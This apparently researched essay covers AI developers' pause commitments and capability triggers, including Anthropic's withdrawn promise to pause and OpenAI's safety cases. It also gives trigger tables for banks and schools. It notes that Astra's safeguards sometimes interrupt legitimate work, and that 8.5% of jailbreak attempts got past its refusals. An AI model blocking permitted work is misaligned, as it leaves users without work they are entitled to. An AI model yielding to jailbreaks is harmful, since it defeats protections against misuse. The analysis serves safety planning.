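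An alarm can also sound too early. If capabilities don't jump, the safeguard in the 16-month plan will be ready seven to ten months before anyone needs it, and the threat may have changed by the time they do. Managers who have paid for two or three such safeguards may start to ignore the alarm.

Only a developer can shrink the margin by stopping training when the alarm sounds. Its model then doesn't improve while engineers build the safeguard, so the margin no longer has to cover those six months and falls from nine months to three. With a jump, it falls to ten. The promise to stop therefore matters a great deal, although it covers only that developer's own models.

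### What happened to the promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It never had to pause. In May 2025, when it could not rule out that its models had reached the level at which they might help an amateur make a biological weapon, it switched on stricter safeguards. It dropped the unilateral promise to pause on February 24, 2026.

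One reason Anthropic gave was that the thresholds had turned out to be much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave an ambiguous result, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had shown less interest in safety than it had hoped, and that one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards planned for later levels. The research organization RAND describes a standard of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

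Competition drove much of this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

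The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. The timing supports the critics, because a promise like this is meant for the moment when keeping it becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it before that moment came.

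The argument about competitors is still serious, since a pause by one company does little if another releases an equally capable model a few weeks later. The argument from unclear tests is weaker. A company can decide beforehand to count an unclear result as a "yes", as OpenAI did with Astra and as Anthropic itself had done with biology. This causes more false alarms but keeps the rule usable.

The current policy replaces the promise with a conditional one. If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months,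 and its board must approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. These reports may be more informative than the old policy. But Anthropic now has to predict what its rivals will do to know whether its promise applies, which the 2023 version did not require.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose policies had contained all nine of METR's elements. The institute campaigned for a pause in 2023, so it is not neutral, though an independent panel did the grading. The institute also noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's internal safety advisory group. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several companies in several countries, including the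 United States and China, began it together under terms that everyone could check.

Weeks later, OpenAI slowed down on its own. Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious of the two, said in the same month that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both decisions would have been hard to predict from the companies' policies.

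By November, many employees of both companies doubted that their strongest internal models could ever be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. That is too few to show how common the doubts are, but the people closest to the tests evidently do not all trust the thresholds to determine whether a model is safe to release. Some staff favoured keeping the models for internal use. Anthropic replied that this would not make a model safe. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, since it involved an unreleased model.

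OpenAI had already proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28. Developers would have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it, much as the builders of a nuclear plant do. Nobody would need to guess which capability level should trigger a pause, because the work would stop by default. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make the documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It also wants developers to agree on shared thresholds, which would answer Anthropic's worry about competitors, but its proposal leaves the exact thresholds open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

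### What a bank or a school could copy

Banks and schools can decide now what they will do when somebody else's test shows that AI has a particular ability, even though a bank cannot pause AI development and few schools could test a model for dangerous abilities.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| Any model completes a simulated attack on a company network in a published test | The bank starts weekly security updates and begins to isolate its old machines |
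| An open-weight model does the same | The bank disconnects every old machine it has not isolated |
| A supplier changes the model inside a product | The school tests the new version before pupils use it |
| A free AI agent completes a term's coursework when a teacher tries it | The school moves half the marks to supervised work |

Each line needs a named person who watches for the trigger and has the authority to act on it.

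Open models take four to seven months to catch up in hacking, and a bank can use that delay instead of an early alarm. A bank that reads the published results every month and needs three months to isolate its machines would be ready four months after the first result, about when the earliest open model might arrive. The bank would still be assuming that the delay will not shrink, although it had shrunk over the previous year. The delay also would not help if a company immediately released an equally capable model and attackers got around its safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, 8.5% of the forbidden requests got past Astra's refusals.

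The 2026 jump gives this idea some indirect support. The AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were public by May, five months before the largest euro-area banks had to send their supervisor a plan. A bank with a trigger tied to such results could have started work then, without waiting for instructions. This shows that a usable signal existed, but it doesn't show that banks with such triggers did better than the rest.

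A yearly exercise would test whether the trigger works. Someone outside the responsible-AI team writes a short, realistic announcement of a new ability and sends it to whoever is supposed to watch for such news. The organizer records how long it takes for the news to reach a person with authority, for staff to list the affected systems, and for them to switch one off. Managers usually guess how long a safeguard will take, and the exercise replaces part of that guess with a measurement. The announcement should be a surprise and cover a different ability each year, so that staff do not just rehearse the last one.

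The evidence on exercises is mixed. In van Merkerk's Dutch workshops, most participants learned something, but few changed what they did. Climate and disaster planners widely use a more formal method, testing a plan against many possible futures to find those in which it fails. Ziosi and colleagues say such methods remain largely untested for the most advanced AI. The Bank of England's 2027 exercise should provide better evidence for financial firms. Because a year is a long time at the recent pace of AI, a bank might also hold an hour's discussion after any major AI release.

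The break-even example suggests that even a small chance of a jump can justify a reserve to pay for the response, and the exercise helps estimate how large it should be. If isolating the old machines would take four engineers three months, the bank needs a year of an engineer's time. Money alone may not secure that time in an emergency, when every other bank is trying to hire the same people. The bank would be safer if it listed in advance the projects its own engineers would drop and paid an outside firm a small fee to be on call.

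Two cases from 2026 show why some spare capacity is useful. OpenAI's new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and the company says meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delay. OpenAI could absorb this, but many of the open-source maintainers who received reports from Project Glasswing had no spare capacity and fell behind on fixes. Neither case includes a comparison between organizations that had spare capacity and ones that did not.

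Winter and Bullock make a similar argument for governments in *Radical Optionality*. They want officials to build expertise, powers to gather information, and rules that can change quickly, before anyone knows what regulation AI will need, because these take a long time to create. Like the case for resilience, their argument does not depend on a particular date. But it does assume a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, so it too contains a loose forecast.

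An organization can act on its trigger only if its contracts allow it. A school that has paid for three years of a tutoring product, with no right to cancel, can only complain when an update gives the tutor an ability the school does not want pupils to use. The school should ask for notice of any model change, the right to keep the old version for a term, and the right to cancel if the new version fails the school's tests.

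The supplier may also withdraw, as Anthropic had to in June 2026. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the interrupted task and continue, but if a bank has connected Astra to its own software, the task stops. A right to leave helps little without another way to do the job. A school can find out whether it has an alternative by switching the product off for a day.
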